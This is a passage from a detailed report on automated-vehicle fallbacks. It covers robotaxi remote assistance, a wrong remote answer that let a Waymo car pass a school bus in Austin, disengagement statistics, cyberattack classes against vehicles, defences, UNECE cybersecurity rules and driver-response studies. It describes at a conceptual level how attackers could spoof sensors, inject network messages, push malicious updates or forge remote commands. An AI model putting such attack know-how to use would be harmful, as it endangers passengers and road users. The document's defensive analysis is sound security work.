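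Smith regards a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for assistance. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. The current SAE standard allows a minimal risk condition in the lane of travel, so Waymo's classification of its cars as Level 4 is defensible. Smith has been pressing for a minimum standard for such stops, and the blocked ambulance is a good reason to adopt one.

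#### What Waymo changed

Waymo has added an alert that warns its staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. Reducing requests is a better remedy than hiring more agents, because extra agents, like extra recovery crews, would have little to do on a normal day. Zoox told the senator that it tracks how busy its agents are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, calls in more staff or moves requests to another centre.

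Waymo's changes are well suited to a power cut, but other emergencies will be different. After an earthquake, traffic signals might be dark while rubble blocks the streets and the mobile network is down, so cars would need more help from remote staff but be unable to request it. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should require some proof that the company can handle an earthquake.

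At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews. It declined to tell the city's supervisors the ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although it had published both numbers two weeks earlier. It also would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

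### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote staff can also give quick but wrong answers. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

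The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, including one who had been behind the Waymo. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

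The companies had assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. His staff rightly say that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance, though it isn't entirely false. A car can reject a suggested path that leads into a cyclist, because its own sensors contradict the suggestion. In Austin, the car requested help because its software couldn't reliably identify what was in view. A wrong answer removes the uncertainty that was keeping the car stopped, and the car has little other information it can use to reject that answer.

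Markey's staff also ask whether the agent had a US driving licence or saw outdated images, but neither is a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines. The car and the bus were both stationary, so a 150-millisecond delay would have made little difference. A hasty look, a poor camera angle or a badly designed screen is at least as plausible.

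Companies try to limit such errors through training and working conditions. Waymo retrains its agents every six months and withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake. Motional's training takes about 60 days. May Mobility's staff get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, whereas Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, by day or night. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that it followed the AVSC's industry guidance. None of the letters gives an error rate, which would be the most direct measure of how well these practices work.

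A safer design would account for how much harm each mistake could do. A car may hit a child if it leaves a school bus too early, but waiting too long wastes only a minute. The software could therefore require two agents to give the same answer before the car passes a possible school bus. The agents would see the same images, though, so a bad camera angle could mislead them both.

Some of Waymo's trouble with school buses came from its software rather than from remote advice. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records a software defect that could make a car stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had already updated the cars when it filed the report in December, a month before the Austin incident.

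In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency identified happened after the software fix, and that the agency wants to know why. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Nobody has published how many of these incidents followed a wrong answer from an agent, as the one in Austin did.

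### What disengagement counts measure

Before the arguments over remote assistance, people usually judged how much help automated vehicles need by looking at disengagements. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has published disengagement reports from companies that test on the state's roads. Under the reporting rule, a disengagement occurs when the automated system detects a failure and switches off, or when safety requires the test driver to take over immediately.

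Disengagement reports don't count remote-assistance requests, because the ADS stays on during them. The reports also cover testing but not commercial driverless service. A company could therefore report very few disengagements while its robotaxis sent thousands of requests a day.

Disengagement counts are also a poor way to rank companies. One company may test new software at difficult junctions while another drives finished software on quiet suburban roads. Each company also has to judge which takeovers were needed for safety. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements, but its testing may well be safer. If regulators or investors reward low counts, they give drivers a reason to wait longer before taking over.

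Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements over 424,331 miles of automated driving in its *Self-Driving Car Testing Report on Disengagements of Autonomous Mode* (2015). In 69 of them, the test driver took over for safety. Engineers replayed these 69 in simulation and found that the car would have hit something in 13 if the driver had not intervened.

The same report gives a cause for each disengagement. Weather caused 13 of the 341 (4%), hardware and software problems caused 119 (35%), and perception errors caused another 119. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern across the industry. It analysed 5,328 disengagements by 12 companies over about 1.1 million miles and attributed 64% to the machine-learning system, which either made an error or decided too late.

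Weather may be a bigger problem than the 13 disengagements attributed to it suggest. Google tested mostly in a dry part of California, and its report doesn't give the number of miles driven in rain or fog. If it was one mile in 50, the weather disengagements occurred about once every 650 miles of bad weather, compared with once every 1,300 miles for all other causes over the whole distance. A company may also record an error caused by bad weather under perception, and a company that doesn't test in bad weather will report no weather disengagements.

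These studies are also old, and the cars they describe are no longer in use. For driverless services, California's newer count of "stoppage events" is more relevant. It covers stops of two minutes or longer in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help, and the figure of 1,593 stops in the power cut comes from it. Waymo objects that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the help was necessary. The count therefore needs careful interpretation, but cities could still use it to learn where cars block their streets and for how long. Waymo released the figure for 20 December voluntarily but treats its regular quarterly data as confidential. San Francisco has asked the state to reject such confidentiality claims. The section on the law covers what operators must report.

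## What does a cyberattack do to the fallback?

Backup computers, remote staff and automatic stops protect a vehicle against accidental faults. An attacker can study these safeguards and plan around them, so a vehicle that survives any single fault may still fail if the attacker causes a chosen combination of faults.

### How an attack differs from a fault

A random fault seldom happens at the worst moment. Suppose a car spends 36 seconds of every hour in places where losing its steering would almost certainly cause a crash, such as fast bends. Only one in a hundred random steering failures would happen there, but an attacker who can track the car could make all of them happen there.

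Even an independent backup may not help against a cyberattack, because an intruder can disable it unnoticed, wait, and then disable the main system. How often each system fails on its own therefore matters much less than whether the same intruder can gain access to both.

An attack that works on one vehicle will often work on every other vehicle with the same software. CHIP's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026), an article on a Polish technology site, adds that competing manufacturers use the same computer chips. A flaw at one chipmaker can therefore expose hundreds of thousands of cars of different brands.

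An attack may also leave every component working, so self-checks may find no fault. The main international rules on vehicle cybersecurity, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), list the deletion or alteration of a vehicle's event logs among the threats that manufacturers have to consider. If an intruder does this, investigators may record the attack as an unexplained fault.

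### Who can still act?

The table shows what people and systems may still be able to rely on in four broad classes of attack, and who can respond to each.

| Attack | What may still be trustworthy | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving sensors or satellite positioning | The controls, the internal network and any sensor the attacker has not deceived | A driver who is watching the road | The user, if the system notices a conflict and issues an alert | The ADS, by comparing sensors; remote staff, if it requests help |
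| Tampering with the in-vehicle network | Mechanical links, and computers the intruder cannot reach | The driver, if the wheel and pedals still work | The user, if the alert and the controls still work | A stopping system on a separate network |
| Compromising updates or fleet servers | Vehicles without the bad update, and controls that software cannot disable | The driver, if the wheel and pedals still work | The user, if they notice the problem and the controls still work | Engineers who halt the update; crews who disable vehicles by hand |
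| Blocking or misusing the remote link | The systems on board, unless the link can command them | The driver | The user, if they are in the vehicle | The ADS |

#### Sensors and positioning

An attacker can deceive a sensor with light, radio waves or an altered object, without access to the car's computers. Level 2 drivers have a good defence because their eyes are independent of the car's sensors. If the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, an attentive driver can see the empty road and press the accelerator. A Level 3 user who is reading can't make this check and may get no alert. At Level 4, a remote assistant might recognise the deception in the camera images, but only if the vehicle's confidence is low enough to trigger a request for help.

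False satellite signals can shift a vehicle's estimate of its position. Map matching should expose an error of a few metres, but it is less reliable in snow, so the vehicle relies more on satellite signals, which an attacker can imitate. Fog also helps an attacker, because sensor readings already conflict and the system has to tolerate larger differences before treating them as suspicious.

#### The in-vehicle network

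In most cars, many of the computers exchange commands over a controller area network (CAN), a 1980s design with no built-in way to verify who sent a message. Unless the manufacturer has added such a check, an intruder who controls one computer can send commands that appear to come from another.

Whether a Level 2 driver can override an attacker depends on how the car's controls work. In most cars, a shaft still connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and a hard push on the brake pedal can work the brakes hydraulically if the electronics fail. Tesla's Cybertruck has no steering shaft, so its driver always needs working electronics to steer. Even with a shaft, the steering motor can push against the driver. Manufacturers limit the motor's force so that the driver can overpower it, but if software sets that limit, an attacker who has broken into the steering controller may be able to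 remove the limit.

At Level 3, the handover to the user is another weakness. After a takeover request, false signals of a hand on the wheel and an attentive gaze could make the system switch off while the user is still watching a film. An intruder could also suppress the request, or trigger it so often that users stop trusting it.

#### Updates and fleet servers

A malicious update can reach the whole fleet through the channel the manufacturer uses for repairs, and it may replace the software that would have detected it. The vehicle may then be unable to recover on its own. Engineers have to halt the update, and crews may have to visit each vehicle that has already installed it.

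An attacker who controls only the dispatch system has less power but can still disrupt traffic. In September 2022, attackers placed bulk orders with Yandex Taxi, a Russian ride-hailing service, and sent dozens of taxis to the same part of Moscow, causing a traffic jam. The human drivers could see the jam and turn away, but a driverless car would have received what appeared to be a valid trip.

#### The remote link

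If an attacker blocks the remote-assistance link, a Level 4 vehicle has to continue or stop without advice, as it would after an ordinary network failure. False advice is harder to deal with because it arrives through a trusted channel. An attacker posing as a remote adviser could give the kind of wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

A remotely driven vehicle depends on the link much more. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines the simplest response to a lost connection, braking to a standstill, and warns that another vehicle may hit the stopped one from behind.

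Suppose a remotely driven car is travelling at 50 km/h with another car 15 m behind it, and the link fails. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind brakes just as hard 1.5 seconds later, the cars collide, because the driver behind would have needed a gap of about 21 m. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the same driver stops with about 14 m to spare. If the car always brakes hard when the link fails, anyone who can block the signal can choose when the crash happens.

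*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) proposes a stricter limit, allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, without a connection. The safety case then depends on equipment in the vehicle rather than on a mobile network. The paper concedes that such a vehicle is Level 4, which weakens the common argument that remote driving lets a company avoid the difficulty of building a Level 4 system.

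### Demonstrations and real attacks

In the best-known demonstration, in 2015, researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They cut the engine's drive to the wheels, so pressing the accelerator had no effect. In a later test at low speed, they disabled the brakes, and the car slid into a ditch even though the driver knew about the experiment and was paying attention.

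Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States and sent owners new software on USB sticks. The researchers had got in through the entertainment system, which should have had no route to the brakes. A decade later, poor separation of the networks inside cars is still a recurring problem, according to CHIP.

In 2025, the security company Kaspersky demonstrated something similar remotely. Gadget's *Kaspersky exposes car takeover flaw* (2025) reports that the company's researchers got from a contractor's public web application into the manufacturer's telematics system, which exchanges data with cars on the road. From there they could install altered software and reach the in-vehicle network. Kaspersky says an attacker could have forced gear changes or switched off the engine while the car was moving. This account comes from Kaspersky itself, which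 sells security products and did not name the manufacturer.

Demonstrations in 2026 reached less critical functions. Early that year, Shubham Shah and Sam Curry found that a default password protected the login servers of two car brands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (2026). They took over a test account, then unlocked and started a car with its owner present. They wrote that they could have done the same to any customer's account on those systems. They gained no control of a moving car's steering, brakes or acceleration, according to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News.

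In another case, researchers from PCA Cyber Security used Bluetooth flaws to hack into a Volkswagen ID.4. Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation* reports that they tracked the car, recorded a conversation and operated the heating, sunroof and wipers. The attack required them to be within Bluetooth range and somebody to accept the pairing. Volkswagen says safety was never at risk. That may be true of the tests, but if the wipers stopped in heavy rain, a driver would be unable to see the road within seconds.

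These cases fit a wider trend. Srijita Basu and colleagues in Gothenburg analysed 413 vulnerabilities that the industry had reported from 2022 to 2024. CHIP reports that the share of vulnerabilities found in mobile apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade. Part of the increase may come from researchers looking harder in those places. The increase still matters for the fallback, because a flaw in a server can affect many cars at once and the attacker doesn't have to be near any of them.

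None of these reports describes an attack on a Level 3 or Level 4 system. Criminals attack the electronics of cars in everyday use, but mostly to steal parked cars. News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to include no report of a confirmed cyberattack on a robotaxi in service. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because operators have little reason to publicise an intrusion.

A successful attack on a fleet might look something like the Wuhan outage. No evidence has emerged that an attack caused the outage, but a passenger stuck in the middle lane could not have known whether one had.

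### Defences that protect the fallback

Engineers limit how far an intruder can get by putting the entertainment system and the mobile connection on one network and the brakes and steering on another. A gateway between the two passes only a short list of permitted messages. It lets a song title through, for example, but blocks a braking command from the entertainment system. This protection fails if the intruder can rewrite the gateway's software.

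Authentication protects the messages themselves. The sender adds a short tag calculated from the message, a counter and a secret key it shares with the receiver. The counter stops an intruder from reusing a recorded message. An intruder without the key has to guess the tag. A 24-bit tag has about 16.8 million possible values, so at 100 guesses a second, an intruder would guess correctly about once every 47 hours on average. By then the receiver would have rejected millions of messages, a clear sign of an attack.

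A valid tag proves where a message came from but not that it is true, so an intruder who controls a computer that holds the key can send false messages with valid tags. Tags also don't protect against a beam of light aimed at a camera, because the light carries no tag to check. The main defence for sensors is to compare several kinds, because the attacker then has to deceive all of them consistently.

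Updates need a digital signature, which the vehicle checks before installing them. The vehicle also has to guard against old software, because a version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. This conflicts with another safety requirement, that the vehicle should be able to return to the previous version when an update fails. An attacker may try to use that ability to reinstall the flawed version. A sensible compromise is to let the vehicle return only to the version it was running just before the update, and only until the new one has installed successfully.

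Intrusion detectors flag unusual traffic, such as braking commands that arrive too often. Deciding how a car should respond to an alarm is difficult because some alarms are false. If a detector raises one false alarm in every 10,000 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day will have one a day. A more sensitive detector, with a false alarm every 100 hours, would produce 100 a day. If every alarm made a car stop, the detector would cause more disruption than most attackers, and an attacker who learned how to trigger it could stop cars without breaking into them. A milder response is for the car to cut its outside connections, keep driving cautiously and look for a good place to stop.

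The last defence is a protected stop. It needs its own computer and power supply, some sensors, and access to the brakes and steering that the main computer cannot block. It should accept very little outside input and reject new software while the vehicle is moving.

However, isolation has drawbacks. A stopping system with a single forward radar can brake in its lane but cannot detect enough of its surroundings to cross to the hard shoulder. If it acts only when the main computer's regular signal stops, an intruder can prevent it from acting by keeping that signal going. The stopping system therefore has to monitor how the vehicle is being driven, for instance by testing whether the planned path runs into something its own sensors detect.

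### What the rules require and leave open

Regulation No. 155 mainly governs how manufacturers manage risk. A manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system that covers each type of vehicle from development through production and until the last one leaves the road. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each type, the manufacturer has to assess the risks, adopt suitable protections and test them. The approval authority then runs its own tests on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. The manufacturer also has to monitor vehicles in use and report to the authority at least once a year.

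An annex links each threat to protections. It requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity of messages it receives, but says only that measures to detect malicious messages inside the vehicle "should be considered", although the main text requires manufacturers to detect and prevent attacks in general. The annex also lists interference with sensors as a threat, but the protection it gives is security for systems with remote access, which does little against someone shining a light into a sensor's lens.

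UNECE requires manufacturers to fix serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe" but sets no deadline. Shah and Curry said the two brands closed the login flaw about two hours after receiving their report. Volkswagen's updates took 18 months. Replacing a password on a server is far easier than testing new software for hundreds of thousands of cars, but a fleet with a known flaw in its stopping system could hardly keep driving for 18 months.

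The regulation's larger gap is that it requires manufacturers to detect attacks but does not prescribe what a moving vehicle should do next. It doesn't require the vehicle to alert the driver, hand over control or stop safely. The manufacturer of a Level 3 vehicle has to decide whether a suspected intrusion should trigger the usual ten-second takeover request or an immediate stop. A takeover request is a poor choice if the intruder may also control the steering.

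UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to document that their software update process is safe and secure, and to tell users what an update changes and how long it will take. If installing an update while driving could be dangerous, the vehicle must not be drivable during installation. In a presentation on the rules, Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, also lists enough battery power to finish the update and the ability to restore the previous version if it fails. These measures protect the installation, but they don't help if a malicious update with a stolen signature installs without error.

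The rules on updates are also changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records a September 2025 proposal that refers to a new series of amendments and notes that manufacturers may have to change their management systems to comply.

The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that Regulation No. 155 corresponds closely to ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 engineering standard, and that the nearest standard to Regulation No. 156 is ISO 24089. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers identify what an attacker might target, trace the possible routes, and rate each attack's harm and feasibility. They then decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk. Feasibility replaces the failure rates used for random faults, and it can change as soon as somebody publishes a new technique. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a security vendor,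 therefore advises manufacturers to keep the analysis up to date and to keep a list of the software in every control unit.

The standard describes how engineers should analyse and manage the risk but leaves the choice of fallback to them, so two manufacturers could both follow it properly and build cars that respond to the same intrusion in opposite ways.

### What operators say about their remote links

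The United States does not apply the two UN regulations, so the public must rely largely on what American operators disclose. The table lists how seven companies, in their 2026 letters to Senator Markey, said they protect the link between vehicles and remote staff.

| Company | Protection it claims |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Encryption, with both ends proving their identity; login with a hardware device; accounts limited to the tasks an agent is certified for; centres that can take over from each other |
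| Tesla | A security framework certified to ISO 21434; login with a hardware device; encrypted commands; limits on speed and acceleration |
| Aurora | No remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator |
| Zoox | A private wireless network that only authorised Zoox devices can use; encryption; login in several steps |
| May Mobility | Digital certificates; rejection of expired or unauthorised commands; a security centre that monitors traffic in real time |
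| Motional | Encryption; segmented networks; threat detection; separation of duties |
| Nuro | Encryption, authentication and redundancy, with details withheld for security reasons |

These measures are sensible and withholding some detail is reasonable, but the letters mostly describe protections rather than the results of attempts to break them. Waymo does say that an outside audit of its remote-assistance programme included cybersecurity. Tesla's letter is inconsistent about an important limit, the speed at which staff can take direct control. One answer gives it as 2 mph or less, and another as only from a standstill.

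Encryption and strict login checks also do little against an authorised employee who misuses the system, or against someone who has stolen an employee's account. Waymo restricts each account to certain tasks, which helps more because it limits the damage. A vehicle that checks every suggestion against its own sensors also limits the damage, provided its sensors and software are sound.

Interiano writes that neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can drive its lorries from a distance, because the lorries have no remote control of steering or brakes. This is a strong argument about the remote-assistance channel, since an intruder there would find no driving function to misuse. It is weaker against an intruder who can change the lorry's software, because new software could add that function. Kaspersky's researchers reached the in-vehicle network by installing altered software.

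### Is a human override worth the risk?

People need a way to override an automated system that an intruder has taken over, because it will not stop on request. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), which reviews incidents with driverless vehicles, found that police and other responders often had to get help from remote staff or disable the automation by hand. If an attacker has also blocked the link to remote staff, disabling the automation by hand may be the only option.

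The opposing argument is that every control that lets an authorized person override the vehicle can also let an attacker do so. The risk depends on how much the override can do and how far away it can be used.

| Override | When it helps | What an impostor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel and brake pedal with a mechanical link | The software is compromised and a driver is on board | Very little without being in the vehicle |
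| Stop control in or on the vehicle | A passenger or police officer sees the danger | Stop one vehicle at a time |
| Remote stop command | Staff discover an intrusion or a bad update | Stop a whole fleet, possibly in traffic |
| Remote driving at up to 10 mph | A stopped vehicle is in a dangerous place | Push vehicles slowly into traffic |
| Remote driving at any speed | The automation has failed but the controls work | Crash a vehicle deliberately |

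The case for local controls, such as a stop button, is strong. Someone could misuse the button, but they would have to be at the vehicle and could stop only that one. The button should cut the automation's control through separate wiring, because an intruder who controls the main computer could block a stop request sent to it.

Remote driving is a poor remedy for cyberattack because it needs a reliable link and computers that carry out the remote driver's commands, and the attacker may control both. It can still be useful for other tasks, such as moving a broken-down car out of a junction. If a car has remote driving for such tasks, a low speed limit enforced by hardware that the remote link cannot change keeps the added risk small.

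A remote stop is the hardest fallback to judge because an operator that discovers a malicious update needs to get its vehicles off the road quickly, but an attacker could use the same command to repeat the Wuhan outage in every city the operator serves. It would be safer to require two employees to approve a fleet-wide stop and to apply it one district at a time. The command should also let each vehicle choose where to stop, so that even a forged command would send most vehicles to the kerb instead of stopping them in the middle lane.

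## How well do people respond to a cyberattack on an automated vehicle?

A brake pedal or stop button helps against a hacker only if someone notices that something is wrong and realises they need to use it. They then have to judge which displays and controls they can still trust, which is difficult because a message on a hacked screen may be false and a car that is driving normally may not continue to.

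Researchers have begun to test how people respond to cyberattacks on automated vehicles, mostly in driving simulators with a few dozen volunteers. They usually imitate the effects of an attack, such as a blank instrument panel or a car that changes lanes by itself. Many of these effects look just like ordinary faults.

### Level 2: noticing without stopping

In *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks*, Aliebrahimi (2022) tested 20 people aged 21 to 48 in a simulated Level 2 car. Each made four drives of about four minutes on a straight urban road, with the speed set to 55 mph (89 km/h). Aliebrahimi told them to monitor the road and take over if necessary, but didn't mention cyberattacks.

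A different attack began in the last minute of each drive. In one, a flashing light repeatedly blocked the view through the windscreen and blinded the car's sensors. In another, stickers on a stop sign kept the car from recognising it. A third made the instrument panel go black again and again, and a fourth made the traffic lights at a busy junction change every two seconds. After each drive, a multiple-choice question tested whether the driver had noticed the anomaly.

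| Attack | Noticed it (of 20) | Stopped the car (of 20) | Noticed it but did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| Altered stop sign | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Flickering instrument panel | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Rapidly changing traffic lights | 19 | 14 | 6 |

In the 80 drives, people noticed the anomaly in 72 but stopped in only 37. The flashing light was the most dangerous anomaly, because the car would hit a pedestrian after about 30 seconds unless the driver stopped. Seven of the 20 drivers did not stop, although the light blocked their view for five seconds at a time. Aliebrahimi designed this scenario to represent extreme sunlight as well as a deliberate attack, so the result is also evidence about glare.

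Drivers could often check the car's sensors against what they saw themselves, but many didn't act on what they saw. Of the ten people who let the car drive past the altered stop sign, eight later answered correctly that the sign had changed.

Aliebrahimi concludes that drivers are more likely to take over when they already know what could go wrong, such as at a red light. A flickering instrument panel has no obvious consequence, and nobody took over when the panel failed.

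Aliebrahimi counts a complete stop as the safest response to all four attacks, which is debatable for the attack on the instrument panel. The car was still steering and holding its speed, and stopping on a fast road is dangerous too. But the driver couldn't know whether the attacker had reached anything besides the panel. Taking over and driving to a safe place to stop would have been a reasonable compromise.

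The test of whether people noticed the anomaly was also fairly easy. The question listed the anomaly among the possible answers, which may have reminded people of it, and they could choose it without having suspected an attack. Drivers who got the question wrong still stopped in five of eight cases. Three of those cases were at the altered stop sign, where the driver may have just seen a stop sign and obeyed it.

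### Level 3: a ransom demand on the screen

In *Under pressure* (2023), Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell examined what people do when an attack appears on the screen without a request to take over. Their 37 participants rode in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while solving a word-search puzzle on paper. On one drive, the displays didn't show the indicators as the car overtook another vehicle. On another, a message with the participant's name demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data. The automation worked normally on both drives.

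Nine people took over after the ransom demand and six after the silent indicator failure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody took over on a third drive when nothing failed. Those who took over steered less steadily than the automation did for the others. One of them crashed about four seconds after the ransom demand appeared.

It is hard to say which of these drivers responded well. The automation was still working properly, so the people who left it on were safe, and the crash happened after a driver took over. But the drivers had no reliable way to know that it was working properly. If the intruder had also gained access to the steering, the 24 people who went back to their puzzles after the ransom demand would have been in serious danger. The SAE definition doesn't resolve this either, because a ransom demand is not a request to intervene and not clearly an evident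 vehicle failure.

*How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022) reports the same uncertainty in the drivers' comments. One asked whether the hackers had reached the tablet or the driving system. Another wasn't sure whether the system would resist an attempt to take back control. Some took the message for spam, and one considered it the carmaker's problem. At least one driver was also slower to notice the message because of the puzzle.

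Payre and colleagues suggest a warning system, independent of the hacked screen, that uses sound and a visual display to tell drivers whether the automation still works. This would answer the drivers' main question, but the system would need its own trustworthy information about the steering and brakes. If it relied on a computer that the intruder controlled, it could falsely indicate that the automation was working.

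### Level 4: pressing a pedal, or having none

People in a Level 4 car have no duty to respond to a cyberattack, but they might want to if it had disabled the fallback and the car had pedals. In *Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, Ban and Jeon (2025) tested 45 people aged 20 to 35 in a simulator. One group of 15 had no other task, another typed on a laptop, and the third typed while playing a spoken word game.

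After about two minutes of driving at 55 mph, a message of roughly 25 words appeared on the central screen with a beep. Each participant saw six messages over six drives. Three were about problems such as a wrong driver's name or a delayed arrival, and three looked more serious, such as a false speed reading or a changed destination. Participants had 30 seconds to respond by pressing a pedal.

Everyone pressed it, taking an average of 3.79 seconds without another task, 4.57 seconds while typing and 4.62 seconds while typing and talking. In the extra 0.8 seconds, the vehicle travels about 20 m. The tasks had a much larger effect on what people knew about the road around them. On a test of this knowledge, scored out of 100, the group without a task averaged 84, while the other two averaged 29 and 30.

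The seriousness of the message did not significantly affect response times, gaze or awareness of the road. Ban and Jeon suggest that people struggle to distinguish critical threats from minor ones as they return their attention to the car. A simpler explanation is that many hadn't finished reading the message before they responded. At a typical reading speed of about four words a second, 25 words take around six seconds, longer than the average response time in any group.

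The results therefore measure how quickly people react when they are told about a problem. A real intruder has no reason to announce the attack, and the driver may have to respond in a particular way, such as by steering towards the hard shoulder. Ban and Jeon acknowledge that the simulated car's driving never changed and that a single pedal press cannot represent a real takeover. Two minutes of typing is also a shorter distraction than an hour's work or a nap.

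Robotaxi passengers usually have no driving controls within reach. Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, put 50 people in the front passenger seat of a simulated robotaxi for three rides through a virtual Coventry. One ride was normal. On another, the car changed its route without notifying the passenger. On the remaining ride, the tablet froze and displayed a demand for money to resume the trip. The order varied between participants, who rated each ride on scales from 1 to 5.

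| Average rating | Normal ride | Silent route change | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Trust fell by about the same amount after either attack, so even a quiet change of route damaged it. But the volunteers were local and may have known the streets. Someone in an unfamiliar city might not notice a wrong turn until much later.

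These ratings are useful to a company that wants to keep its customers, but they don't measure what passengers would do. The tablet in the simulator had an SOS function, so a future experiment could record who uses it, how soon, and what they tell the person who answers. It could also test whether frightened passengers try to get out in traffic, which stranded passengers in Wuhan had to consider.

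### Do training and warnings help?

Telling drivers in advance what to do produced the clearest improvement. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response* and the thesis *Factors influencing driver response toward an instrument cluster cyberattack* describe the same experiment, in which 50 people manually drove a heavy vehicle rated at 26,000 lb (about 12 tonnes) on real roads. The researchers attacked the instrument cluster at the same place on the route. Because the vehicle was driven manually, the results don't include the delay of taking back control from automated driving.

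One group knew nothing about a possible attack and took an average of 30.29 seconds to react. A second group, warned that an attack was possible, took 16.12 seconds, and a third, given the same warning and a basic response protocol, took 7.53 seconds.

Everyone with the protocol stopped. In the uninformed group, 83% of professional drivers (about five of six) stopped, compared with 9% of ordinary drivers (about one of 11). The result for ordinary drivers is close to Aliebrahimi's, where none of 20 stopped when the instrument panel failed. Professionals may be more used to treating a failed gauge as a reason to pull over.

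With the protocol, ordinary drivers travelled 224 m during the attack, compared with 828 m in the uninformed group. The journal article calls these stopping distances, but hardly any ordinary drivers in the uninformed group stopped, so the 828 m figure probably depends on how long the attack lasted. For professional drivers, the distance fell from 520 m to 254 m.

The protocol may have worked because drivers who knew to slow down and stop when the instruments failed didn't need to work out whether a hacker or a loose cable was responsible. But they had received their instructions just before setting off, so the experiment didn't test whether they would remember them a year later. Even 7.5 seconds would be far too long if the attacker had turned the steering wheel instead of disabling the gauges.

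In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?*, Parker, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared training with in-car warnings in a simulator experiment with 32 drivers aged 18 to 26. One group received about ten minutes of training, another received warnings during the attacks, a third received both, and a fourth received neither. During the attacks, the drivers heard a siren with no emergency vehicle in sight and saw false warning lights. Finally, the experimenter repeatedly steered the car from lane to lane. Ban and Jeon class this as a Level 2 study, but Parker and colleagues describe no automated driving.

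Training multiplied the odds of pulling over by about 6.6, and training with warnings multiplied them by about 52. If a quarter of untrained drivers pulled over, for example, about 69% would do so with training and about 95% with training and warnings. Both multipliers are very imprecise. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2 to 24 for training alone and 6 to 480 for training with warnings.

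Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed the same drivers' speed and reaction times in *The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks*. Training shortened the time to the first reaction by about nine seconds, with a confidence interval of roughly one to 17 seconds. For the siren and the warning lights, a glance at a mirror or the dashboard counted as a reaction, so a faster reaction didn't always mean the driver had acted to control the car. Trained drivers were also more likely to slow down.

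Drivers looked at the warnings, but warnings alone didn't make them significantly more likely to pull over. The wording may be partly responsible, so the experiment is better evidence against vague warnings than against warnings in general. For the siren and the false warning lights, the message said only that comfort and convenience might suffer and that the driver might be distracted. Only the message about the lane changes told drivers to slow down and prepare to pull over.

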